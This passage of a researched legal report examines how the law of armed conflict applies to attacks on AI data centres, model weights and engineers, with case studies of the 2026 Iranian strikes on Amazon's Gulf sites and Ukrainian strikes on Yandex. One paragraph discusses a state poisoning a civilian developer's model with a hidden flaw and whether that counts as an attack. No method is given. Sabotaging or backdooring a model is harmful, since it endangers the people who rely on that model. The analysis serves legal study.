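In an armed conflict, states may destroy some property that they could not lawfully destroy in peacetime, and the owner usually gets no compensation. Abuwasel cites as precedent a 1923 arbitration over a British company's telegraph cables, which the US Navy had cut during the 1898 war with Spain. The tribunal held that the United States owed no compensation for a legitimate act of war.

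The law of armed conflict applies once states are fighting each other, whoever started it. The physical destruction in case 4 might be enough by itself to bring it into force, but the deleted work in case 3 probably would not be. Attackers may target only military objectives, and Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains the two-part test for what counts as one. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

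A company's data centre becomes a lawful target only if that particular site serves the armed forces, for example by storing intelligence or running a model that helps to choose targets. A defence contract with the company isn't enough. A site that trained a model the army has since deployed elsewhere doesn't qualify either, because destroying the building would no longer hinder the army. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must presume the site to be civilian.

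A company that serves both the public and an army puts its civilian customers at risk. If one data centre runs a popular chatbot and also analyses targets for the army, most lawyers would treat the whole building as a military objective. They disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to the civilian servers inside it. The United States and Israel do not count this damage separately when an attacker cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the attacker must count it.

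That disagreement affects proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. On the ICRC's view, a strike could be unlawful if it meant losing thousands of civilian servers for a small military gain. On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths from interrupted medical services, but not the inconvenience of a banking app that stops working.

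*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that a data centre can be a military objective even if its data is backed up elsewhere. A *Just Security* analysis reaches the same conclusion but adds that the attacker gains less from destroying a site whose data survives. Keeping copies in several places could therefore make a strike disproportionate.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. According to Just Security's explanation of the ICRC's view, this might mean using a cyber operation against the military servers instead of bombing the building. The law of war could then favour an operation like case 3, which may be an unlawful breach of sovereignty in peacetime.

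Research that has no military use yet is harder to classify. An object's purpose, meaning its intended future use, can make it a military objective, but according to Just Security, the attacker must be nearly certain of that use. A company training a general commercial model that an army might buy one day should be protected. If the company is training a model for the army to use in the current war, the attacker has a much better argument for targeting it, because the military advantage need not be immediate.

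American military doctrine goes further and also treats objects that help to sustain a war, such as an enemy's oil exports, as lawful targets. Most other states reject this. If the doctrine extended to AI companies whose earnings support the war economy, it would expose the American AI industry to attack more than almost any other country's.

### Whether spoiling a model is an attack

The targeting rules apply mainly to "attacks", which the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". A cyber operation that destroys chips, or that cuts power in a way likely to injure people, clearly qualifies. States disagree about whether an operation that stops a computer without breaking it is also an attack.

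In its 2019 paper, France counts a cyber operation as an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, and the victim has to act to restore it. This would cover the six-week stoppage in case 3. Israel argued in 2020 that loss of function counts only if physical damage is also expected. Most of the Tallinn experts took a middle position, that loss of function counts if the victim has to replace physical parts. Some would also count having to reinstall an operating system.

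The protection of civilian property covers "objects", which may not include training data or weights. Most of the Tallinn experts thought data was too intangible to be an object, and Israel agrees. France treats civilian content such as bank and medical records as protected. If data is not an object, a state at war could erase a civilian developer's weights without attacking a civilian object. UNIDIR, by contrast, raises the possibility that military data could be a lawful target.

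The hidden flaw in case 1 and the mediocre run in case 2 are even less likely to count as attacks, because the computers keep working. In wartime, a state might therefore have more freedom to poison a civilian developer's model than to stop its servers. The state must still take constant care to spare civilians, and the poisoning could count as an attack if the state expected the flawed model to injure people.

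The developer's staff have stronger protection than its buildings. Civilians lose their protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) explains that under the ICRC's guidance, scientific research and weapons design do not count as direct participation, even when they are essential to the war effort. An engineer who trains a model for the army is therefore not a lawful target. Hickey and colleagues caution that an aggressive enemy might argue that engineers who refine a model for identifying targets are lawful targets. An engineer working inside a military objective may also die in a lawful strike on the building.

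### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

The 2026 physical strikes on data centres show that governments at war are prepared to bomb them, but not whether those governments would regard corrupting data as an attack.

Iran began with strikes on Amazon's data centres on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked it. Abuwasel reports that the strikes impaired two of the three data-centre clusters in Amazon's Emirates region and one in Bahrain, and that banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem suffered outages. Water from fire suppression added to the damage. Six months later, according to Mint, Amazon was still "unable to restore access to the resources and data" hosted solely at two of the damaged facilities.

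Both sides continued their attacks. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, describes further damage to Amazon's sites in Bahrain in March and April. It also reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A second missile attack on an Amazon site in Bahrain followed in late July, according to Egypt Independent. In December CNews' *Иран пригрозил ударами по американским дата-центрам* (2026) reported that a senior Iranian security official, Mohsen Rezaei, had named AI data centres among possible targets if the fighting resumed.

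Iran has given more than one reason for the strikes. State television reported that the Guards struck in March "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. Iranian state media also claimed the US military was using Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's servers for intelligence analysis and war simulations. After the July strike, Iran said again that Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence.

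The first reason fails legally because, as Just Security points out, an attacker has to establish what a site is for before attacking it. The other two would be good reasons if they were true of these buildings. Amazon does work for the Pentagon, sharing a $9 billion military cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. But nobody has publicly shown that any army used the Gulf sites, and Just Security doubts that the United States would keep its most sensitive work there, because US rules generally require military data to stay in the country or on US bases.

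Lawyers disagree about whether Iran's strikes on data centres were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes, while Just Security argues that too little information is public for a definite judgement. *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, accepts that only data centres with a real military role are lawful targets, but defends the strikes by assuming that the data centres Iran hit had such a role. The disagreement is mostly about facts that Amazon and its military customers could disclose but have reasons to keep secret.

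### The strikes on Yandex

The strikes in Russia did more direct harm to AI research. In late September Russia hit data centres in Ukraine. According to Mehr News, Russia claimed that they processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. One strike destroyed a Kyiv site owned by the hosting company MiroHost. Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* that only about one in twenty customers was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

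Ukraine responded in October. According to Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), its drones hit three of the technology company Yandex's data centres in four days. The first, hit on 8 October at Sasovo, housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Further strikes hit sites belonging to the bank Sberbank and the social network VKontakte. Payments, taxis and online shopping stopped working for many Russians, and some courts postponed hearings.

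Yandex restored most of its main cloud services within days, but outside experts expected the damage to its AI work to last much longer. The company had trained models on American Nvidia chips, which are hard to replace because of sanctions and a worldwide shortage. The attack is the clearest known case of one state physically setting back another's AI research. But the two countries were already at war, so it is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to such an attack in peacetime.

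Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a Romanian summary of a Politico article, reports that Ukraine wanted to disrupt military planning and communications. That aim would be lawful if the Russian army relied on those data centres. A senior official also told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia they could respond in kind. Retaliation does not make a civilian data centre a lawful target, because the 1977 protocol, which binds both countries, forbids reprisals against civilian objects.

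Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence research institute, told Politico that the attacks probably violated humanitarian law. That is difficult to confirm without knowing what ran on the servers. Harm to Russia's general AI ambitions would not be enough to justify the strikes, because a possible advantage in a later war is not a definite military advantage. The Sberbank strike may be the hardest to defend, because Mint describes that data centre as still under construction. Ukraine would need good evidence that the Russian military was going to use it.
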